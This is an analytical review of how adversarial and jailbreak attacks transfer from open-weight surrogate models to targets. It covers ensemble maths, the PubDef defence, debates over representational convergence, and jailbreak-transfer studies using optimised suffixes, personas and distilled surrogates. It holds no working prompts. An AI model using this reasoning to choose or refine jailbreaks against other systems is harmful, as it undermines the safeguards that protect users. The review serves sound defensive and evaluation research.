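Using more surrogates and using surrogates that are more similar to the target can both help an attacker, but the two effects interact. A simplified calculation, which does not come from any of the studies, illustrates how.

For a small step along a surrogate's gradient, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to the cosine between the two models' gradients. Suppose that *n* surrogates and the target all have gradients of length 1, and that the cosine between any two of them is *r*. The attacker steps along the mean of the surrogates' gradients. The dot product of this mean with the target's gradient is *r*. The squared length of the mean is the average of all *n*² dot products among the surrogates' gradients. Of these, *n* equal 1 and the rest equal *r*, so the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing *r* by the length of the mean gives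 the cosine between the mean and the target's gradient:

cosine = *r* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

As *n* grows, this approaches √*r*. The table also gives the step the attacker needs if a perfectly aligned attack would need a step of 0.2.

| Cosine between any two models | One surrogate | Ten surrogates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 (step 2.00) | 0.23 (step 0.87) | 0.32 (step 0.63) |
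| 0.5 | 0.50 (step 0.40) | 0.67 (step 0.30) | 0.71 (step 0.28) |

Convergence raises the ceiling, from 0.32 to 0.71 in this example, but it makes extra surrogates less valuable. An unlimited supply more than triples the cosine when the models are dissimilar, but adds only about 40% when they are similar, and most of that 40% comes from the first ten surrogates.

An ensemble also lowers the similarity an attack requires. If people notice any step larger than 0.5, the attacker needs a cosine of at least 0.4. With one surrogate, *r* must therefore be at least 0.4, but with enough surrogates any *r* above 0.16 is sufficient. If *r* is 0.2, for example, the attacker needs 16 surrogates. A growing stock of varied open-weight models could therefore increase transfer even if representations stopped converging.

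Adding surrogates helps less, however, when they resemble one another. If the surrogates have a cosine of *s* with one another and *r* with the target, the ensemble's cosine with the target cannot exceed *r*/√*s*. For near copies with an *s* of 0.9 and an *r* of 0.1, that limit is about 0.105, however many are used. A thousand lightly modified versions of one open-weight model would therefore hardly be better than the original. Ensembles would also become less useful if open-weight models came to resemble one another without becoming more like closed ones.

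Real attacks do not follow this calculation exactly. Liu and colleagues (2016) measured cosines close to zero between the gradients of their ImageNet classifiers, and found that ensembles did not help targeted attacks that took a single gradient step. Their successes came from searches that took many steps and recalculated the gradients at each one. The formula does not describe where such a search ends, so it can suggest how the number and similarity of the models affect an attack, but it cannot predict transfer rates.

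### Training against public surrogates

Defenders can also download the public models that attackers use as surrogates. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses these models to train image classifiers that resist transfer attacks from them. The defence assumes an attacker who can inspect every public model for the task and use known attack methods, but cannot train a new surrogate. The attacker can submit some altered images to the target but cannot refine an attack through many queries. The defender keeps the weights and training data secret and relies on other safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on use, to stop attacks that need many queries.

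Sitawarin and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a source model and an attack method, the defender chooses a classifier, and the defender's payoff is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images. In a small version, the attacker had four sources and one method, and the defender had four classifiers, each trained against one source. When both sides randomized their choices optimally, the defender's expected accuracy was 73%. A single classifier trained against all four sources was 90% to 96% accurate against each. But when the defender can choose any weights for the classifier, there is no known efficient way to calculate the best strategy, so PubDef relies on rules of thumb.

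In choosing which sources to train against, Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source's training procedure mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups: ordinary models, models trained to withstand blur and similar corruption, and two groups adversarially trained against different kinds of pixel change. PubDef uses one source from each group, or three sources in all where one group had too few suitable models. Variety among the sources again mattered more than their number. Leaving out the corruption-trained source on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while training against all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about one point.

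"PubDef: Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models" tests PubDef against 264 combinations of 11 attack methods and 24 source models. Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under the most effective attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Best standard adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
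| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef had trained against only three or four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy against the others was less than two points lower on the CIFAR datasets and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable attacks occupy a fairly small set of directions, so a defense that blocks a few attacks also blocks many others. If so, the weaknesses that models share help attackers but also make their attacks easier to anticipate.

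Attacks prepared on ensembles of four sources did no better than the best single-source attack, leaving PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But these ensembles were small and used simple averaging, and an earlier defence gives some reason for caution. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) also trained classifiers on attacks made with other models, and they later acknowledged that more elaborate transfer attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy. Liu and colleagues (2024) made their attacks on two adversarially trained models more successful by adding surrogates, and one of those models had been defended in this way.

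PubDef works only if its assumptions hold. An attacker with the weights can reduce the defended model's accuracy to zero, so PubDef cannot protect an open-weight model. On CIFAR-10, an attacker allowed 1,000 queries reduced accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 88.9%. A well-funded attacker could also train a private surrogate, perhaps using the target to label the training data.

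The developer of a closed chatbot could take the same approach by training it against attacks prepared on open-weight models, and could repeat the training as new models appeared. But PubDef covers only small changes to pixels. Possible jailbreaks vary much more, so a few training attacks might represent them far less well.

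## Are models' representations converging?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different designs, training goals and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Images and text are similarly partial records of the world. A photograph of an otter and a sentence about one both carry information about the same animal, so a network that learned enough from either kind of data should recover much the same structure.

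Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the representations of models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks resembled one another more than those of weaker models did. They then compared language models with vision models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, but the match reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

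"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. Training a model on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models can compute more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. A large network could also fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, of which there are fewer.

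These are arguments rather than experimental results, and they apply to general-purpose models. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one narrow job may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also mention that models could converge because AI researchers share preferences and hardware. That would make models alike without bringing them closer to reality, and the similarity might end if those preferences or the hardware changed.

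Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument covers an idealised world of separate events, and networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In the best such network, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If pictures and sentences each identified events perfectly, these values would be the same for both, and so would the arrangement of their representations. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues found that representations of more detailed captions matched those of the pictures better, as the argument predicts.

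### Two measures of similarity

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of *n* inputs, a researcher finds the *k* other inputs closest to it in model A and the *k* closest in model B, and counts how many appear in both sets. The score is the average shared proportion:

overlap = (1/*n*) × Σ (number of shared neighbours of input *i*) / *k*

Suppose that two very simple models represent each sentence by a single number, its position on a line, and that *k* is 2.

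| Sentence | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The train is late | 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2. The train has been delayed | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3. The bus broke down | 3 | 5 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| 4. Otters eat fish | 8 | 7 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 5. Otters hunt crabs | 9 | 8 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 possible neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. They differ only in the position of the bus, which is near the trains in model A and near the otters in model B.

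Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Klause and Bunzel used on image classifiers, takes account of distances as well. The researcher subtracts the average representation from each input's representation, then calculates the dot product for every pair of inputs. This gives each model a table *K* with *n* rows and *n* columns. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

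CKA = Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) × *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*_B(*i*, *j*)²)

The two models in the example have a CKA of 0.92. Rotating all of one model's representations together changes neither score, which is useful because separately trained models have no common set of axes. But stretching some distances more than others can lower CKA without changing any input's neighbours.

Even unrelated models score above zero on both measures. Shuffling model B's sentences at random would give an expected overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 in the example but only about 0.01 with 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

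### Shared training data and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested two possible causes of similarity by training pairs of small models with the same architecture. To test the effect of shared data, they gave both models training sets of the same size and varied their overlap from none to complete. CKA rose with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, whether measured on the kind of data the models had trained on or on unfamiliar data. The only exceptions were some results for a small network that compresses and reconstructs images.

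One experiment varied only the task, using pictures that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures, with labels that overlapped to varying degrees. At the lowest overlap, one classifier named the shape and the other named the digit. At the highest, both named the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap. However, the number of categories also grew, from 8 or 10 to 800, so the more detailed labels may account for part of the rise.

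Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks, and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures show how closely similarity followed overlap, not how much it rose, and the figure for tasks alone comes from a different dataset. Even when data and tasks increased together, there were exceptions on two of the image datasets, where classifiers with fewer tasks in common were more alike on familiar kinds of images.

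This suggests that developers who train on much the same web text for much the same purpose will get similar models, whether or not greater capability brings models closer to reality. This similarity could stop rising once the overlap in training data stopped growing, and could fall if developers relied more on private data. Li and colleagues did not test large models or pairs with different architectures, so it's unclear how much of the similarity between today's chatbots comes from shared data and purpose.

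### Correcting for chance

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, width and depth. Width is the number of values in a representation. The CKA of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to their width divided by the number of inputs, so wider models get higher scores. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

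To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that a picture of a train might be paired with a caption about otters, and then find the best match again. They repeat this many times and set a threshold *t* that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (score − *t*)/(1 − *t*), or zero if that is negative. For example, a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

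Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

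The correction may remove too much, however. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that when researchers search for the best match among many layers, the threshold rises with the number of independent directions a model's representations use. If larger models use more directions, the correction subtracts more from their scores and can hide a real increase. In the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and size into one of −0.85, and this fall was predictable from the features of individual models. In comparisons of fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with size. It therefore remains unclear whether models' overall geometry converges.

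*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Aristotelian view confuses two distinctions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on distances. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It measures the proportion of links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. This score also rose with capability after correction, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

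They then weighted each shared link by how similar its length is in the two models. If the ratio of the two lengths is *r*, the weight is exp(−|log *r*|/τ), so a smaller τ is stricter. The table shows how much of each score remained and the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other.

| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
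|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter settings reduce the weights, so the scores were bound to fall. More significantly, their rise with capability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those inputs are.

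The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as the local score. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but they show no established trend with model size.

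Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because it depends on how many inputs researchers compare. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) uses collections of up to 15 million captioned pictures. In larger collections, an input's nearest neighbour was closer to it in both the language model and the vision model, but often was no longer the same in both. This could mean models agree only on coarse distinctions, such as trains versus otters. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall in overlap at least partly to the measure, since an input's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a larger collection. When the number of neighbours, *k*, grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) instead measures how highly an input's nearest neighbour in one model ranks among its neighbours in the other, and reports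 results consistent with neighbour overlap.

### Language models compared with one another

These disputes mostly concern similarity between language models and vision models. Someone transferring a jailbreak usually works with two language models, and their similarity could follow a different trend.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares 14 models, or 91 pairs, on 75 shared behaviours. It measures a pair's capability by how well the weaker model predicts Wikipedia text. After correction for chance, neighbour overlap rose with capability (a rank correlation of 0.40), but CKA did not (−0.38). Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similarly two models rank all the distances between inputs, showed the clearest rise (0.68). RSA covers distant pairs of inputs as well as near ones, so this result suggests that convergence isn't purely local.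 As capability rises, models seem to become more alike in which pairs they place closer together, but not in how much closer they place them.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, measured something closer to what an attacker exploits. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a model's activations would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions were arranged relative to one another in 23 language models from five families. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, a chance-corrected version of CKA averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

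Part of this agreement comes from the fixed table each model uses to turn its final activations into words. The tables alone scored 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow kept the tables but replaced the trained layers of ten models with random ones, the score was 0.57. By this measure, training the layers makes models more alike. But similarity rose with size only up to about one billion parameters (weights), then levelled off in models of up to 32 billion. This is evidence against attacks transferring increasingly well, but it fits the claim that models are already similar enough for open-weight models to remain useful surrogates.

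Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that training made models' representations less alike. They recorded the activations of 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between models was 0.864 when their weights were random and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, so the result doesn't depend on CKA's problem with width. They suggest that the networks' shared design makes them process inputs similarly before training, and that training then makes them less similar.

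The convergence premise concerns weaker and stronger trained models, so this result does not refute it. Similarity could fall early in training and rise again as models become capable. But the result does show that a high similarity score can mean little, since a network with random weights cannot answer a question or refuse one.

Usama and Chang also divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models converge in how they process a question and diverge in how they produce an answer. The size of this gap is doubtful, because they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. Murphy and Brostow also found considerable similarity between activations in late layers (a CKA of 0.76), although their inputs were ordinary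 text rather than problems.

A model's architecture may affect its representations as much as its capability does. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that process text from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with a fourth that processes it in both directions. Architecture type predicted CKA better than developer or training data source did. However, neighbour overlap did not separate the two types, and four models are too few for a general conclusion.

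Jailbreaks often use unusual text, so it also matters whether similarity extends beyond ordinary sentences. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 language models. RSA was highest for ordinary sentences. It was still about 0.48 when they replaced one word in each sentence with an invented one, then fell to 0.38 for lists of real words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. The models' representations were therefore still somewhat similar for gibberish, but similarity could be lower for an optimised suffix, which is stranger than a list of pronounceable invented words.

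In another test, Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version. Paraphrasing lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Swapping who did what to whom made little difference. Adding or removing a negation, as in "nobody is riding the bicycle" and "a person is riding the bicycle", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. So two models can agree closely overall, even though some changes in meaning lower their agreement sharply and others barely affect it.

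Wu and Khosla also found much less agreement among close neighbours than across all inputs. RSA was about 0.53 overall but about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. This is compatible with the Aristotelian view, which is about which kind of agreement grows with capability, not which is currently greater. The distances between close neighbours also vary little, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve.

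### Which convergence would an attack need?

Two models might have the same neighbours, geometry, decision boundaries or refusal behaviour. If all their distances match, their neighbours must match too, but models with the same neighbours can have different distances. Decision boundaries also depend on how the later layers use the representation.

If both models in the earlier example placed the five sentences exactly where model A does, every similarity score would be perfect. Even then, if one model refused to discuss anything to the right of position 4 and the other refused to discuss anything to the right of position 2, only the second would refuse to discuss the bus.

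The same problem affects the gradients that an attacker follows. Let *J* be the table of how each number in the representation changes with each number in the input, and let *w* be the direction in the representation along which the model becomes less likely to refuse. The input change that weakens refusal fastest is *J*ᵀ*w*, the transpose of *J* multiplied by *w*. Two models with identical representations for all inputs have the same *J*, but they may have different *w*. For example, if the input and the representation are the same two numbers, and one model's refusals depend only on the first number while the other's depend only on the second, the two gradients are perpendicular. A small step along one model's gradient then has no effect on the other's refusals. Real models may also differ in *J*, since researchers measure similarity only on a sample of inputs.

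Usama and Chang found that two models can represent problems similarly and still answer them differently. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.951 on problems where the models gave different answers and 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer. The two sets contained different numbers of problems, which can affect uncorrected CKA, so it is uncertain which set really had the more similar representations.

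They also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% it would have scored by always making the more common prediction. But when they removed the corresponding directions from a model's activations, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a test on more problems. Models may therefore share information that has little effect on their behaviour. An attack that altered only this information would transfer to a second model's representations without changing what that model does.

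Murphy and Brostow come closest to measuring shared gradients. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation that maps one model's directions onto another's, then used that rotation to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Adding a transferred direction to the second model's activations changed its predictions for other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own direction (rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones). Different models therefore respond similarly to matching internal changes.

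An attacker could not repeat this on a closed model, because fitting the rotation and adding the direction both require access to its activations. The attacker instead has to find an input that produces the right internal change in both models. Murphy and Brostow's directions are averages over many contexts, whereas a jailbreak only has to work in one.

Their main tests used base models, which have had no safety training, so the results cannot show whether models refuse for similar reasons. Usama and Chang mainly tested models trained to follow instructions, but measured their answers to ordinary problems rather than their refusals. To find out whether two chatbots share weaknesses in refusal, researchers have to try jailbreaks on both.

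## Does similarity between language models make jailbreaks transfer?

Angell and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on 20 open-weight chatbots and checked whether similar models were vulnerable to the same ones. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model received 313 harmful requests in 33 versions, one for each jailbreak method, which made 10,329 prompts. The methods included personas, appeals to authority, ciphers and optimised suffixes.

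Chatbots answer partly at random, so every model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers in total. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or something useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1. Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak's average score its strength. They count it as a success on the target if the best of its ten answers scores at least 0.5.

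Angell and colleagues measured similarity by comparing each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours in the two models, using 10,000 harmless instructions. The score is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in either. If two models share 44 of 100 neighbours on average, the score is 44/156, or 0.28. If they share 67, it is about 0.5, and few pairs scored higher than that. The researchers took the representations from a layer four-fifths of the way through each model. They chose this layer because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship between similarity and transfer may look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

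### Predicting which jailbreaks will work

They measured transfer between each pair of models by calculating the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which shows how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts whether it will succeed on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source doesn't help predict success on the target, and a value of 1 means that it separates the successes from the failures perfectly.

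The AUROC measures how useful a surrogate is for choosing attacks, not how often attacks transfer. Suppose someone ranks ten jailbreaks by their strength on the source. If only the top two work on a well-defended target, the AUROC is 1, although eight attacks failed. If all except the top two work on a badly defended target, the AUROC is 0, although eight succeeded. With a good surrogate, an attacker could pick out the few prompts worth trying on a closed model, even if most jailbreaks fail there. Unlike the transfer rates in the vision studies, the AUROC does not rise merely because a target is easy to fool.

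None of the most similar pairs had a low AUROC. Among less similar pairs, the AUROC varied widely and was sometimes high. So in this sample, high similarity was enough to make one model a good guide to another, but it wasn't necessary. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose more consistently with similarity, and Angell and colleagues suggest that the link strengthens as models grow. But only six of the models are that large, and four of the 15 pairs they form are within a family.

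In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more similar to each other than models from different families, but they probably also share much of their safety training, which alone could explain shared gaps in what they refuse.

A high AUROC can also arise without any shared flaw, because some prompts are poor jailbreaks. Angell described a request with its vowels removed, which a model misunderstood and answered harmlessly. If two small models both fail to decode such prompts, the prompts will score low on both, which raises the AUROC. Models of similar ability may also have similar representations, so shared ability could account for some of the correlation.

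The same problem affects a comparison between kinds of jailbreak. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the published version of the study, that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. The result fits the premise that similarity makes jailbreaks transfer, but a cipher can also fail to transfer because the second model cannot read it.

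An audience member at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence that a model's general way of representing text is involved, but accepted that one could construct counterexamples. Closed developers routinely change what a chatbot refuses between versions, and they can do so while leaving most of its representations alone. Transfer from open-weight models could then fall even if similarity did not.

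### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by running their distillation experiment on three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to harmless instructions, while taking steps to preserve the student's own refusals.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, their similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

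The first test of transfer used the original 10,329 prompts. The researchers selected those that were strong jailbreaks on the student and averaged their scores on the teacher, again using the best of ten answers. The average rose in all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for a strong jailbreak. Angell described the gains as perhaps "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the pair with the biggest models.

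The prompts and the teacher stayed the same during this test, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. Apart from random variation in the answers, the average could rise only because a different set of prompts now counted as strong on the student. Suppose 100 prompts work on a student and 40 of them also work on its teacher. If the student learns to refuse 20 of the 60 that fail on the teacher, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 50% (40 out of 80).

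Something similar happened with one well-known persona prompt. Qwen-2.5 7B originally complied with it almost every time, while Llama-3.1 8B was much more resistant. After Qwen was trained to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it became much more resistant too. Angell presented this as a single striking case and drew no general conclusion from it, but it does show that a student model can pick up its teacher's resistance as well as its weaknesses. An attacker whose surrogate shares both with the target can better predict which jailbreaks will work, and so wastes fewer attempts. But the first test gives no reason to think that similarity exposed any new weakness in the teacher.

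The second test is closer to what an attacker would do. Angell and colleagues optimised new suffixes on each student, before and after the imitation training, and tried them on the teacher. Suffixes from the trained students transferred better at every threshold, and by a wider margin for larger models. The prompts were new, so searching on the trained students may have found real weaknesses in the teachers. Selection could still explain part of the gain, because the researchers again counted only suffixes that were strong on the student.

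Imitation training also changes more than similarity. A student that copies a teacher's answers may pick up its tone, formatting and tendency to follow odd instructions, any of which could affect which jailbreaks work. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues point out that they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That may explain the mismatch, but we would also expect a mismatch if imitation improved transfer in some other way.

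They also distilled one Llama model into a smaller one and found that similarity hardly changed, but the comparison for this pair doesn't cover transfer. If transfer had stayed flat there while rising in the other pairs, that would have been good evidence that similarity causes the improvement. The experiment shows fairly convincingly, in three pairs of models, that training a model to imitate a target makes it a better surrogate. It is weaker evidence that the change in representations is the reason.

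### Easy targets and hard ones

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, propose a defence against transferred jailbreaks. Before testing it, they measured how attacks transfer among 20 open-weight models, most with about seven billion parameters. They optimised suffixes for 100 harmful requests on each model and tried them on 19 of the models, collecting one answer per prompt. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they counted every prompt, including those that had failed on the model they were optimised on.

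They then sorted 13 of the models into three families and compared transfer rates with four measures of similarity, this time using harmful prompts. Two of the measures, CKA and RSA, are also used in studies of convergence. "Variance explained" measures how well a linear formula predicts one model's representations from another's. The "distance ratio" compares how clearly two models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the transfer rate, averaged over both directions.

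| Measure of similarity | Pairs within a family | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| RSA | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Within model families, more similar models shared more attacks, but between families they shared fewer. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude from the within-family result that attacks transfer because models share representations. The between-family result matters more for closed models, since an attacker's surrogate usually comes from a different developer than the target.

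Differences between the targets could explain both columns. Suffixes from every source worked at most 1% of the time on Llama-3 and Phi-2, but 60% to 82% of the time on NeuralChat. Suffixes prepared on Llama-3 worked only 1% of the time on Llama-3 but 73% of the time on NeuralChat, so they can hardly be exploiting a flaw that the two models share. NeuralChat may be so weakly defended that almost any odd string is enough, or it may often answer the request without any suffix.

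Averaging the transfer rates in their table shows how much the target model matters. The averages below cover the six models they assign to the Mistral family and the five they assign to the Llama family, and exclude attacks on the same model used to prepare them.

| Source | Target in the Mistral family | Target in the Llama family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | 48% | 8.9% |
| Llama family | 43% | 7.7% |

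Changing the target's family made a difference of 35 to 39 percentage points, compared with five or less for changing the source's family. Against Llama-family targets, suffixes from the Mistral family did slightly better than those from the Llama family.

This pattern is enough to produce a strong correlation within families. The 15 pairs within the Mistral family had nearly perfect CKA scores, and each had an average transfer rate of about 30% or more. The other 11 pairs, from the Llama family and a third family containing Qwen and Yi, all had rates below 20%. If all 15 Mistral pairs rank above the other 11 on both similarity and transfer, the expected rank correlation is about 0.73, even if the order within each group is random. Most of the +0.91 correlation could therefore come from the Mistral models being both very similar to each other and poorly defended.

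The negative correlations have a similar explanation. Llama models closely resemble Qwen and Yi models, with an RSA between 0.72 and 0.84, but all of them are fairly hard to attack, and transfer between the two groups averaged 8%. The Llama and Mistral families have an RSA of only about 0.1, but transfer between them averaged 26% because one model in each pair was easy to attack. The negative correlations therefore show that differences in robustness can outweigh whatever effect similarity has, and are not evidence that similarity protects a model.

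The choice of models also affects the correlations. Wertheizer and colleagues left out Hermes-2, a relative of Mistral, because its suffixes worked well on related models but those models' suffixes worked poorly on it. Including Hermes-2 lowers the correlation with CKA within families from 0.91 to 0.78. The exclusion therefore removed evidence against the premise, a similar model that resisted transfer. They also defined the families partly by similarity, placing Baichuan2 in the Llama family because its representations resembled Llama's, although it does not descend from Llama.

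Comparing sources against a single target holds the target's robustness constant. Starling and OpenChat have an RSA that rounds to 1. Suffixes prepared on OpenChat worked on Starling 78% of the time, slightly more often than Starling's own (75%), while suffixes from the other 17 sources worked 34% to 58% of the time. Against OpenChat, Starling's suffixes worked 73% of the time and those from other sources 28% to 57%. So near copies make unusually good surrogates. At lower similarity, the advantage is hard to find. Zephyr has an RSA of 0.95 with both models and Llama-2 only about 0.1, but Llama-2 was the better source against both.

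If that pattern holds generally, the similarity that helps an attacker is more like the similarity between two versions of the same model than between models from competing developers. But this evidence covers only two targets and one kind of attack. Llama-3 may also be less robust than measured, because Wertheizer and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, and Angell considers even ten far too few to detect rare failures. A model that refuses a hundred times may comply on the thousandth attempt, and someone attacking a popular chatbot can often try again.

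### A defence that pushes representations apart

If similarity allows attacks to transfer, making a model less similar to others should protect it. Wertheizer and colleagues built their defence on this idea, training a model to represent harmful prompts differently from another "anchor" model, as measured by CKA. Other parts of the training pushed harmful prompts towards refusal and kept the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

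On Mistral-7B, the defence cut the success rate of 2,000 suffix prompts from 36% to 1.1%. It also cut the rate to about 1% or less on four other models, but their rates had started below 3%, which left little room for a reduction. Some of the defended models' answers were fluent but empty, describing invented devices or procedures. The researchers checked these answers by hand and counted them as failed attacks.

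The result is weaker evidence for the transfer premise than it first appears, given what happened when the researchers varied how hard the training pushed the representations apart. Over-refusal here is the change in how often Mistral refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Push away from the anchor | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Success of attacks from other models | Change in over-refusal |
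|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| Chosen setting | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Without the push, Mistral remained twice as similar to the anchor as at the chosen setting, yet no attacks succeeded, because the rest of the training had made it refuse more of everything. The push was useful because it helped confine the refusals to harmful requests, and Wertheizer and colleagues describe its role as containment. They also report that the push alone can stop nearly all attacks. At that strength, however, it garbles the model's harmless answers too, and a model that can't write coherently can't give harmful help, however similar it is to the anchor.

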